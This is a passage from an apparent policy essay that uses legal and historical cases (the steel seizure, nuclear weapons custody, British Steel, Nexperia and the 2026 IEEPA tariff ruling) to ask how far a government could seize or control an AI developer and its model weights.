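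The later case most favourable to the president is the Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). After Iranian militants took Americans hostage at the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, President Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's property in the United States under IEEPA, the 1977 law that lets the president restrict foreign-linked transactions in a declared emergency. The agreement that freed the hostages in January 1981 required the United States to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, was suing for about $3.4 million over work connected with an Iranian nuclear power plant. It argued that the president had no power to take its case out of court.

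Rehnquist, by then a justice, wrote the opinion upholding the president's actions. IEEPA gave the president clear authority to cancel court orders that tied up Iranian assets and to send those assets out of the country. No statute expressly let him suspend the lawsuits, but Rehnquist upheld that too, because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle Americans' claims against foreign governments, had passed laws on the assumption that they would, and had not objected to this settlement. Rehnquist found Jackson's categories useful but treated them as points on a spectrum from congressional permission to prohibition.

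A president who wanted control of an AI model could use this reasoning to argue that related laws and congressional silence together amount to permission. Congress has passed several statutes on exports, defence production and foreign transactions that give presidents broad discretion, and government lawyers could present them as a pattern. The Court considered the scope of one such statute in its February 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs.

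But the resemblance to *Dames & Moore* is limited. Presidents had been settling foreign claims since the eighteenth century, but they have no comparable record of seizing companies in peacetime without a statute. The firm also kept its claim and could pursue it before the tribunal. Rehnquist stressed that the decision was narrow and did not give presidents a general power to settle claims, even against foreign governments.

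### Three orders to an AI developer

Suppose a president believes that a foreign state is about to steal a powerful AI model. He declares an emergency and, without citing a statute, sends officials to take over the developer's data centres and weights. The government would argue that Congress has never addressed the seizure of AI models, so the order falls in the zone of twilight. The developer would argue that Congress has passed laws on seizing industrial facilities and that the president, like Truman, has ignored their conditions, so his power is at its lowest ebb.

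The developer probably has the better argument about the data centres, because they are plainly facilities. Its case is less certain for the weights. Existing seizure laws fit them badly, so a president would find those laws harder to use but could more easily argue that Congress left the subject open. The developer could reply with a case from 1804 that Clark relied on in his opinion. Congress had authorised the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports, and the president had told the navy to stop ships coming from them as well. The Court held that by allowing one kind of seizure Congress had ruled out the other. The developer could argue that laws that mention plants and mines but not software likewise rule out seizing the weights.

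Suppose the country is at war, the developer refuses a mandatory military order, and the president seizes its facilities under 10 U.S.C. 4882. If the statute covers what he has taken, he has maximum authority, and the developer will almost certainly lose on the constitutional question. Its lawyers would therefore argue about the statute's wording, as Montgomery Ward's did, and say that training or copying a model is not manufacturing. If they won, the president would be in a weaker position than if he had found no statute, because he would have gone beyond limits that Congress set, which is close to what Truman did.

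In the third case, the president asks Congress for power to take custody of frontier models in an emergency. Congress debates and rejects the proposal, then passes an inspection law instead. The president seizes a developer anyway. This case is the closest to 1952, and Jackson would put the president's power at its lowest ebb. The inspection law matters because Frankfurter relied on both what Congress had rejected and what it had enacted in place of seizure. If Congress had rejected the bill and passed nothing instead, Vinson's point that rejecting a proposal does not prohibit anything would carry more weight. Either way, a president who asks Congress for the power risks weakening the case for acting without it later.

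### Acting before the courts, or ignoring them

A common objection is that none of this would restrain a sufficiently determined president, who could ignore a ruling or get what he wanted before one arrived.

Truman gave up the mills within minutes of the ruling, during a war and knowing that a strike would follow. The ruling stunned him, and he was still attacking it years later in his memoirs. His compliance is good evidence that court orders can bind a president even when he thinks national security is at stake. But it is evidence from one president, who had already told Congress that he would accept its decision. Defiance would also have been difficult, because executives of the companies that had sued to get the mills back were running them. To keep producing steel against a court order, Truman would have had to replace those executives or send in troops.

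The worry about speed is better founded. The companies went to court within half an hour and the Supreme Court moved unusually fast, but Truman still held the mills for nearly eight weeks under an order the Court ruled unlawful. Judge Holtzoff let him keep them at the start, and the appeals court did so again after Judge Pine ruled against him. If jhallard is right that a coerced model would fall behind its rivals within about three months, a president who held one for 55 days would have it for more than half its useful life. Unlike a steel mill, a model can also be copied, so he might keep a copy after returning the original.

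A security partnership between the government and an AI developer could make it harder for a court to stop a seizure. In 1952 the government depended on the steel companies to operate the mills it had seized, which gave the court's order practical force. If government staff already guarded a developer's data centres, held the decryption keys and knew how to run the model, a president could use the model before a judge had heard the case, and could keep using it afterwards without the company's help.

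## The dispute over who held American nuclear weapons, 1946 to 1967

Truman's steel order gave him legal possession of mills that other people went on running. He had already spent years managing a similar gap between authority and physical control inside his own government. He alone decided whether the United States would use nuclear weapons, but from 1947 until 1951 a civilian agency held the complete bombs and lent them to the armed forces only briefly, for training. The agency and the military argued over custody for two decades, which makes the case a useful test of the idea that a government with authority over something already controls it.

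### A civilian holder

The US Army built the first atomic bombs, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the Army to keep them. Congress overruled him after a bitter debate, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians, to develop, make and keep the weapons. The president could direct the Commission "from time to time" to deliver bombs to the armed forces.

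The act did not say who could order the use of nuclear weapons. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that Truman had reserved that decision for himself after the bombings of Japan. In 1948 the Secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, was still asking whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might authorise their use, according to an account published by CrimeReads. That September a National Security Council paper confirmed that the president would decide. Civilian custody therefore had a firmer basis in statute than the president's sole authority.

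At first it made little difference who held the bombs. In April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn that he had only about 13, none of them assembled, according to the Pentagon's declassified *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense [Atomic Energy], 1978). The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken at least weeks to launch.

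### The request of 1948

Speed mattered more once the Soviet Union began to pressure West Berlin in 1948. The military argued that it needed the bombs ready under a single command, and that the men who would use them in battle needed experience handling, assembling and repairing them. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. He also wanted the people inspecting them to be able to improve the design. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Commission, conceded only that it could not keep custody of bombs at overseas bases.

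James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, took the request to Truman on 21 July. Forrestal's note, *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), records his two main reasons, that whoever had to deliver the bomb should hold it and that authority should not be divided. Lilienthal answered that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because using it would have wide diplomatic consequences.

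The meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to Lilienthal's journal entry, *Meeting with the President* (1948). Lilienthal told Truman that the technical questions were not decisive, and that the Commission could hand over the weapons effectively if the president declared an emergency. Royall complained that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy was spent on weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Lilienthal thought Royall's remarks could hardly have reassured a president who doubted whether he could trust the military with the bomb.

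Truman had told Forrestal six days earlier that he did not want a lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. At the meeting he said that responsibility for using the bomb was his and he meant to keep it. He then refused the request, calling custody of atomic weapons "the proper function of the civil authorities". His formal reply also cited the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. He told Forrestal privately that he might reconsider after the autumn elections.

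Truman could have given the military the bombs and still kept the decision to use them. Today's arrangement is roughly that, with the weapons in the military arsenal and only the president able to order their use, according to CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*. Civilian custody added a safeguard, because an officer who wanted to use a bomb without orders would first have had to get it from another agency.

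### How the weapons changed hands

The military did most of the work of guarding and maintaining the bombs well before it had custody of them. At one storage site, code-named Baker, the Commission had 11 employees and the armed forces had about 500, including some 200 guards and two bomb-assembly teams of 77 men each. By 1950 nobody could argue that soldiers were unable to look after the bombs, because they were already doing it under the Commission's supervision. According to the Pentagon history, at least one commissioner in the spring of 1951 considered the Commission's custody "an empty concept". An AI developer that relied on government staff to guard and maintain its systems could likewise end up with custody in name only.

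The early bombs could be transferred in stages because the nuclear core was a separate capsule that a crew inserted before use. In June 1950 Truman gave the military 90 bomb assemblies without cores for training. After the Korean War began that month, he also let it keep assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, while the Commission held the cores in the United States, ready to be flown out.

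On 6 April 1951 Truman approved the transfer of nine complete bombs to the Air Force, which moved them to Guam in June. He had decided before he called in the Commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean. In September 1952 he agreed that the military should hold all nuclear weapons stationed abroad, and as many at home as it needed to be ready for war, but he kept the decision to use them for himself.

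Most of the weapons moved under President Dwight Eisenhower, who wanted them near the aircraft, ships and missiles that would deliver them. The table gives the number each side held at the end of June.

| Year | Atomic Energy Commission | Armed forces | Armed forces' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
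| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

Censors removed the figures for how many weapons each of the two holders had from the Pentagon history. The President and the Bomb's entry on that history notes that the government released some of those figures in another study.

In 1955 Eisenhower made an exception for the most powerful bombs, those above 600 kilotons, or about 40 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Commission kept custody of these even at air bases and on ships, so it had to send its own people to look after them. The Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, complained that the presence of a civilian custodian on a warship could reveal to a spy what the ship was carrying. By 1957 the Commission was using commanding officers as its custodians wherever the bombs were dispersed, so the military held bombs that were formally in civilian custody.

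Eisenhower gave up the exception in 1959. According to the Pentagon history, the armed forces then had about 82 per cent of the stockpile, well above the table's figure for that June. Its compilers warn that accounting methods differed before 1961. Wellerstein puts the military's share at 90 per cent of some 18,000 weapons by the time Eisenhower left office.

By 1966 the Commission was due to keep only about 1,800 weapons, or 6 per cent of the total, all at military storage sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving them up, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967. The military won full custody largely because the Commission no longer saw any point in opposing it.

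Wellerstein stresses that no single decision brought this about. Speed seemed more important once the Soviet Union had the bomb, and later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal. Newer weapons also had their cores sealed inside, so it was impractical for one agency to hold the core and another the rest. But he argues that the weapons could have been designed differently if civilian custody had been the priority, so he does not treat the technology as an independent cause.

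If the armed forces are treated as the party seeking control, custody rises from low in 1948 to high by 1959 on the scale used for the seizures. Service rises from partial to high because the military could now use most of the weapons without waiting for a transfer. Direction scores partial because the military said what weapons it needed, but the Commission developed them and the president set the production programme. Terms score low in 1948 and partial later, when Eisenhower gave commanders some advance permission to use the weapons. The dispute did not test stopping.

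### What possession changed

Separate custody slowed the military down. In 1953 the Commission estimated that a presidential order would reach its storage sites in 12 minutes, but the Pentagon objected that this assumed ideal conditions. A practice alert in June 1955 exposed potentially serious delays in authorising transfers and notifying the sites. The cores were also separate from the bombs, so a bomber that left a threatened base with a bomb but no core had to land again before it could attack.

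In April 1956 Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of the Commission's finished weapons if senior commanders declared a defence emergency, so they no longer needed his specific approval to get the bombs. The same year he gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States, and in 1957, Wellerstein writes, he let field commanders use them in certain other situations without asking him. Advance permission would have been of little use to commanders who had no weapons. Once they had them, a president worried about a surprise attack had a practical reason to share some of his authority to use them.

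Possession also affected how many people had to agree. Under procedures adopted in 1960, when the automatic transfer ended, the Commission's custodian released a bomb only after the military site commander presented a signed certificate containing a code word that the two agencies had chosen together. These procedures covered only the weapons the Commission still held, so the armed forces did not need a second agency's agreement for the weapons they already had.

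A separate holder could delay a lawful order from the president. Eisenhower directed the Commission to release more weapons in January 1961, four days before he left office. In February its acting chairman told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that it would wait so he could review the plan. Kennedy approved it in May, except for additional weapons to support allied forces. The Commission released one batch, then held back the rest while it asked what he meant by keeping a "substantial reserve". The White House did not settle the question until late June at the earliest. The Commission had no power to veto the order, but its delay gave Kennedy time to change the plan before the weapons moved.

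The risk of unauthorised use was most obvious in Europe. By early 1960 some allied aircraft were on 15-minute alert with complete American bombs on board. American custodians watched over them, and US officials maintained that the United States still had custody of the bombs. NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control that taking a weapon without permission would require "an act of force", but did not say how much force. At some missile sites, launching required one key held by an American officer and another held by an allied officer, and the Pentagon history says American custody there "hung by the thin thread" of a single key.

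### Coded locks

A congressional subcommittee toured the European bases in late 1960. Its leader, Representative Chet Holifield, had warned for years that civilian control was eroding. The subcommittee doubted that the alert arrangements were legal and recommended fitting a "permissive action link", a coded lock, to every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

The lock kept a weapon from working until its crew entered a code, which they did not have until someone higher up released it. Feaver (2017), a political scientist who studies civilian control of nuclear weapons, explains that a thief or other unauthorised user could not set off a locked weapon. A bomb could therefore sit ready on an aircraft without the pilot or the guard being able to use it. The lock did much of what separate custody of the cores had once done, without requiring the cores to be flown across the Atlantic.

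In April 1962 Kennedy ordered the Commission to develop the locks as quickly as possible for weapons assigned to allied forces. By June 1965 the policy also covered weapons for American forces in continental Europe, with priority for those on alert. The United States then had more than 5,900 nuclear weapons in Western Europe. The policy did not return any of them to civilian custody or cover the whole arsenal. Feaver describes the locks as protection for weapons in remote places near potential battlefields.

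The locks could also block an authorized use. Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, and Feaver points out that measures that serve one aim can undermine the other. A lock that stops a rogue crew will also stop a loyal one if the code fails to arrive. Giving more people the code in advance reduces that danger but makes unauthorized use easier.

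### Where the comparison breaks down

The president had authority over both sides in this dispute. The 1946 act let him move any bomb by directive, and the government had owned them all from the start, so there were no shareholders to compensate. The Commission could argue with him and stall, but it could not take him to court as the steel companies did. Its custody was therefore a strong check on military officers but a weak one on a president who had made up his mind, as Dean discovered in 1951. An AI developer that held its own weights would be a more serious obstacle to a president, so a government that gained custody from a developer would gain more than the Pentagon gained from the Commission.

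The American weapons in Europe are a closer parallel to the relationship between an AI developer and a government, because neither the United States nor its allies could give the other orders. The United States kept ownership of the weapons, posted its own custodians and eventually added locks, rather than rely on an ally's promise to ask before using them.

Custody arrangements for nuclear weapons never had to deal with copying. In the late 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission lent bombs to the military for exercises and got them back, and both sides could count them. An AI developer could not count the copies of its model weights this way, and encryption keys would no longer protect the weights once someone had saved a decrypted copy.

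## British Steel and Nexperia, 2025

In 2025 two European governments intervened in companies with Chinese owners. The British government had no power to take over a failing steelworks, so Parliament passed a law in a day to grant that power. The Dutch government could use an existing law to intervene in the chipmaker Nexperia, but most of the company's chips passed through a factory in China, where Dutch orders had no force.

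### A law in a day

British Steel's works at Scunthorpe have the last two working blast furnaces in the United Kingdom. Jingye Group, a Chinese company, bought British Steel out of insolvency in 2020. It spent more than two years negotiating with the government over aid for replacing the furnaces with electric ones, and by March 2025 it said it was losing £700,000 a day. On 24 March the government offered £500 million. Jingye refused the next day and said it would consult the workforce on closing the furnaces.

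At first the government was inclined to let the Scunthorpe blast furnaces close. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026), officials advised ministers on 28 March not to intervene. The Department for Business and Trade told the auditors that it then had neither the budget nor the legal power to intervene. Three days later it learned that cancelled orders and diverted cargoes had left the works with only days' worth of some raw materials. A blast furnace that cools is difficult and expensive to restart, so the closure might soon have been hard to reverse. The government offered to buy the materials itself, but talks with British Steel's owner, Jingye, failed on 9 and 10 April.

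On Friday 11 April the government announced that it would recall Parliament from its Easter break. Both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the next day, and it came into force the same day. AJ Bell's *UK business secretary in British Steel instructions amid emergency law* reports that nobody opposed it. Jingye complained in a statement carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, that the whole process had taken "just six hours". The government could act this quickly partly because officials had included new legislation among their emergency options as early as October 2024.

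### What the Act allowed

The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (UK Parliament, 2025) has only ten sections. It applies when a steelmaker has stopped, or might stop, using assets in England and the business secretary considers it in the public interest to keep them in use. The business secretary can then direct the company and its directors in writing to hire staff, appoint officers, make payments or stay out of insolvency proceedings.

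If the company disobeys, the minister may do anything the company itself could do to keep the assets in use. That includes entering the site, "using force if necessary", and requiring anyone there to help. The minister can recover the cost from the company or its parent group. Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The Act allows the minister to set up a compensation scheme but does not require one.

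The minister can act as soon as there is a risk that the company will disobey. By contrast, the main American law on unfilled military orders applies only after a company has refused an order or failed to deliver. But the British Act allows directions only for the "continued and safe use" of existing assets, so ministers could keep the furnaces burning but had no clear power to replace them with electric ones.

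The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* objects that the Act gives the minister wide discretion and that his directions are "disguised legislation" which Parliament does not scrutinise. Parliament passed the bill exactly as it was introduced. When the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, issued his first directions that Saturday, a government source would not give journalists details of them.

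### Fifteen months at Scunthorpe

The National Audit Office later disclosed that Reynolds had told British Steel to maintain the furnaces, report daily and give officials access. Officials and advisers from the accountancy firm EY were on site that evening. Jingye's representatives lost access to the premises and the company's accounts. On the Monday, British Steel appointed an interim chief executive. On 25 April, the works' stocks of iron ore pellets were one day's supply above their minimum level. A ship carrying more arrived on 30 April, and both furnaces kept running.

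The government had little trouble keeping the workforce, whose jobs the takeover had saved. The permanent staff grew from 3,683 to 4,052 by the end of January 2026, and managers told the auditors that some people who had left were coming back. Old machinery and breakdowns were a bigger problem, and helped keep steel production below the weekly plan almost every week.

By the end of January the department had spent £377 million, of which £359 million, or about £1.2 million a day, went to the company. The department expected the total to exceed £642 million by June. That was more than the grant Jingye had refused, and it included no investment in electric furnaces. The auditors noted that the department had intervened "without a clear exit strategy".

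Throughout this time Jingye owned all of British Steel's shares but could not enter its premises or run the business. That ended with a second law, the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act, which received royal assent on 15 July 2026. The government took ownership the next day, according to Railway Pro's *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry* (2026).

An independent valuer must now decide whether Jingye should get any compensation, DW reports. Jingye says the government told it that British Steel had "no value". Jingye has opened consultations under an investment treaty, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026), and was still demanding payment in late August.

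### Could Congress move as fast?

The British Steel case is strong evidence that a determined government can quickly give itself a power it lacks. Parliament passed a law allowing forced entry only 15 days after the advice not to intervene. If the government had already been guarding the Scunthorpe works under some kind of security partnership, it would have taken custody perhaps a day sooner, since officials were inside within hours of the vote.

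A US president could not count on the same speed. A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, and British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Truman asked Congress for a seizure law in 1952 and did not get one. The politics were also unusually easy in 2025, because a foreign owner wanted to shut a loss-making plant that employed thousands of people. Such laws are rare even in Britain, where, according to American Legal Blogger (2025), Parliament had last responded to an industrial crisis this way in 2008, when it allowed the government to nationalise the bank Northern Rock. A bill to seize a successful American AI developer would probably face opposition from its investors and many of its staff.

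### The Dutch order

Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese technology company. It makes simple chips in bulk for cars and consumer electronics. Most of its silicon wafers, the discs on which chips are made, come from factories in Germany and the United Kingdom. Plants in Asia then cut the wafers into individual chips, package them and test them. In Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), the head of Nexperia's Chinese business said that about 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, in southern China. The share finished in China may have been higher, because Nexperia has another plant in Wuxi.

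On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. It lets a minister give orders to the owners of goods when the minister thinks this is necessary to keep the goods available in preparation for emergencies. Members of parliament later asked in written questions which emergency he had in mind (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

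In a letter to parliament dated 14 October, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Karremans accused Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company Zhang owned. Karremans had kept the order from the public for 12 days, until others revealed it. The United States put Nexperia on a trade blacklist around the same time, but the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, according to Dutch News (2026).

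According to the same letter, Nexperia had held voluntary talks with the ministry about economic security since late 2023, and the talks had gone well. Cooperation with the government therefore did not protect the company from an emergency order once officials stopped trusting its chief executive.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year. The minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's supply of chips, but ordinary production was to continue. In a second letter, dated 19 November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs (2025) insisted that the order was not a takeover and that it gave the state only a supervisory role.

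A court changed Nexperia's leadership. On 1 October several of the company's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. The judges concluded that there were well-founded reasons to doubt Nexperia's management. They suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a casting vote and placed all but one of the shares under a trustee. The Dutch state joined the case to explain its order, but the order and the case were legally separate. The minister's power amounted to a veto, so Zhang might have kept his job if the directors had not sued.

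### China's export controls and the split

On 4 October, four days after the order, China imposed export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites, which then needed licences to supply customers. Licensing was slow and uncertain, which left customers short of chips and forced some to stop production. Sterling and Meijer of Reuters reported that the dispute disrupted carmakers' supply lines around the world. Nexperia's plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept delivering as usual, but they could not replace the supply from Dongguan.

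On 1 November, the United States and China announced a deal to resume exports. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after 50 days in force, once China seemed to be granting licences. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called the suspension a "constructive step" in response to China's goodwill. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites, and the court's measures stayed in place.

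Karremans argued that without the order, Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have disappeared. If he was right, the order protected important production capacity. But it was meant to secure Europe's chip supply, and the dispute that followed badly disrupted that supply in the short term.

The Dutch intervention also failed to hold the company together. Nexperia's Dutch parent owned its main Chinese subsidiary outright, yet by September 2026 it had no access to the Chinese plants, and those plants could not get European wafers. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials blamed Wingtech and local managers for the split. In October, head office complained that the Chinese subsidiaries would not give it a substantive answer, even about their finances.

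The Chinese business found local wafer suppliers instead. It began trial production in July and August 2026 and expected its three main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year.

Dutch and Chinese courts then took opposite sides. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. In August a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). In early November, Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reported that Nexperia had sued Wingtech, its own Chinese unit and Zhang in the Netherlands.

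On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says the fines for disobeying could reach €300 million, that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors. According to Wingtech, the officials' preferred plan would leave Wingtech with the Chinese companies and give outsiders control of the rest. The officials deny they are currently trying to divide Nexperia.

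### The two cases compared

The scores below cover what each government gained from its emergency law, leaving out the Dutch court's separate measures.

| Kind of control | British Steel | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Not tested | Partial: the minister could block transfers out of Europe, but could not stop the Chinese plants acting alone |
| Service | High: both furnaces kept running, though below planned output | Low: China halted most deliveries within days |
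| Terms | High: Jingye lost its say over how the works ran | Not tested |
| Direction | Low until July 2026: the law covered only the existing assets | Low: the minister could veto plans but not make them |
| Custody | High: officials were inside the same evening | Low: the state took possession of no plant |

The British government got far more control than the Dutch government, even though it had to pass a new law and the Dutch used an existing one. The British law was broader, and everything the government needed to run was in one English town. Even with the same powers of entry, the Dutch law would not have got officials into Nexperia's plant in Dongguan.

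### AI developers with sites abroad

A developer's data centres at home are like Scunthorpe, because officials can enter them once a law allows it. Those abroad are more like Dongguan, but an AI model, unlike a chip, can be copied in full to each place. A government that wants to use a model needs only one working copy, so a domestic data centre with the weights and the keys might be enough, but a government that wants to stop the model needs control of every copy.

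A foreign data centre could also break away more easily than Nexperia's Chinese business, which spent most of a year replacing European wafers. A data centre that already had the weights and keys could keep serving customers without interruption. Its model would become outdated, perhaps within months, unless enough researchers were also abroad to train a new one. An allied host government might help an American president shut the site down, or it might keep the model for itself.

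The United States would probably have less difficulty than the Dutch government had with Nexperia. Wingtech and its founder were largely beyond the reach of Dutch courts, while the executives of most American developers live in the United States. A judge could order those executives to shut down a foreign site or hand over its keys, and jail them if they refused. The order would fail if nobody in the country could carry it out, and Bostrom's safeguards for investors are meant to bring about that situation.

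A security partnership could remove that obstacle before any emergency. To protect the weights from spies, a government might insist that the developer keep them and the keys only at guarded sites within the government's own territory. That would be a sensible security rule, and it would also give the government a chance to take custody of both, which it might not get by seizing a company that kept them abroad.

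## The Supreme Court's ruling on emergency tariffs, February 2026

An American president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress, whereas British ministers had to ask Parliament for an emergency power in 2025. The declaration lets the president use powers that Congress has already written into other laws. Presidents have relied most often on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law that Carter used to freeze Iranian property. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA did not allow President Donald Trump to impose tariffs.

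### How a national emergency works

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency but does not define one. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) explains that a declaration only gives the president access to otherwise dormant powers in other statutes. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents often do. Carter's declaration over the Tehran hostages is still in force, along with dozens of later ones.

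Congress passed the Act because earlier emergencies had never ended. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee studying the effects of ending Truman's 1950 Korean War emergency, the only one then known to be active, discovered three more. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983. Congress then had to switch to a resolution that the president can veto, so ending an emergency against his wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, according to a U.S. Senate hearing. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 such resolutions, and only one had become law.

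Trump's first term showed how hard it is to reach the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. In 2019 he used an emergency declaration to divert $3.6 billion from military construction projects to a wall on the Mexican border. Both houses voted twice to end the emergency (Weitzman 2021), but Trump vetoed both resolutions and Congress could not override him. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind his tariffs on Canada, and in February 2026 the House passed a similar resolution by 219 to 211. Neither vote reached two-thirds, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) predicted that a veto would stand.

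### What IEEPA allows

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counted 71 emergencies, and IEEPA was the only or main statute behind 65 of them. To use IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States.

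The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* then allows the president to investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit dealings such as buying, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting. The dealings must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". He can also demand records of them under oath and freeze property during an investigation.

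Freezing property does not transfer ownership. The president can confiscate property under IEEPA only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who took part or helped. President George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take Iraqi government funds.

IEEPA also does not authorize the president to restrict personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of "information or informational materials".

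### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. Under the first, he put tariffs of 25 per cent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 per cent on most Chinese goods. Under the second, he charged at least 10 per cent on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total tariff on most Chinese goods was 145 per cent.

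Two small businesses challenged the tariffs in one court, and five small businesses and 12 states challenged them in another. Both courts ruled against the tariffs, but the government kept collecting them while it appealed. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Trump, six to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that tariffs are taxes, and that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The government conceded that the president had no tariff power of his own in peacetime, so its case depended on two words in IEEPA, "regulate" and "importation". Roberts wrote that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made the law partly unconstitutional. No president had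 read IEEPA as granting a tariff power in almost fifty years.

The six justices in the majority split three to three over the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear language from Congress before reading a vast power into a law. Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, applied the doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. He cited the warning from the 1952 steel case that emergency powers tend to produce emergencies. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough to decide the case. She calculated that IEEPA's verbs and objects combine into 99 possible actions and that, leaving aside the disputed power to regulate imports, none of the other 98 raises revenue.

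Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that presidents had long used tariffs to regulate imports. In 1975 an appeals court had upheld President Nixon's import surcharge under the same words in an older law, and Congress copied those words into IEEPA two years later. Kavanaugh also found it odd that a president could ban a product but not charge a tariff on it. The majority answered that the power to tax is different in kind from the power to ban, not a milder form of it. I find the majority's reading of the text persuasive, though the 1975 ruling gives the dissent a serious historical argument.

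Kavanaugh also thought the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, and cited *Dames & Moore*, in which the Court let a president suspend lawsuits against Iran without clear authorization from Congress. All six justices in the majority called that decision "exceedingly narrow". Their reading weakens the argument that a president could treat several related statutes and Congress's silence as permission to take over an AI developer.

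The major questions doctrine may protect a developer less than the ruling suggests. Kavanaugh pointed out that six justices would not apply it to foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three in the majority who do not accept it at all. If the government justified an order to a developer as a response to foreign spying, the developer might have to win on the ordinary meaning of the statute.

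### The replacement tariffs

Kavanaugh predicted that the president could impose most of the same tariffs under other laws, and listed five. Trump first used section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 to put a 10 per cent tariff on imports from around the world. That section allows tariffs for only 150 days, so this one was due to expire on 24 July unless Congress extended it.

The government then turned to section 301 of the same act, which covers unfair foreign trade practices and requires an investigation before the government can impose tariffs. In June it proposed tariffs on sixty economies, according to the Atlantic Council's *Can Section 301 effectively replace IEEPA?* (2026). Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire* reports that, the day before the temporary tariffs expired, officials announced new ones of 10 and 12.5 per cent on most imports.

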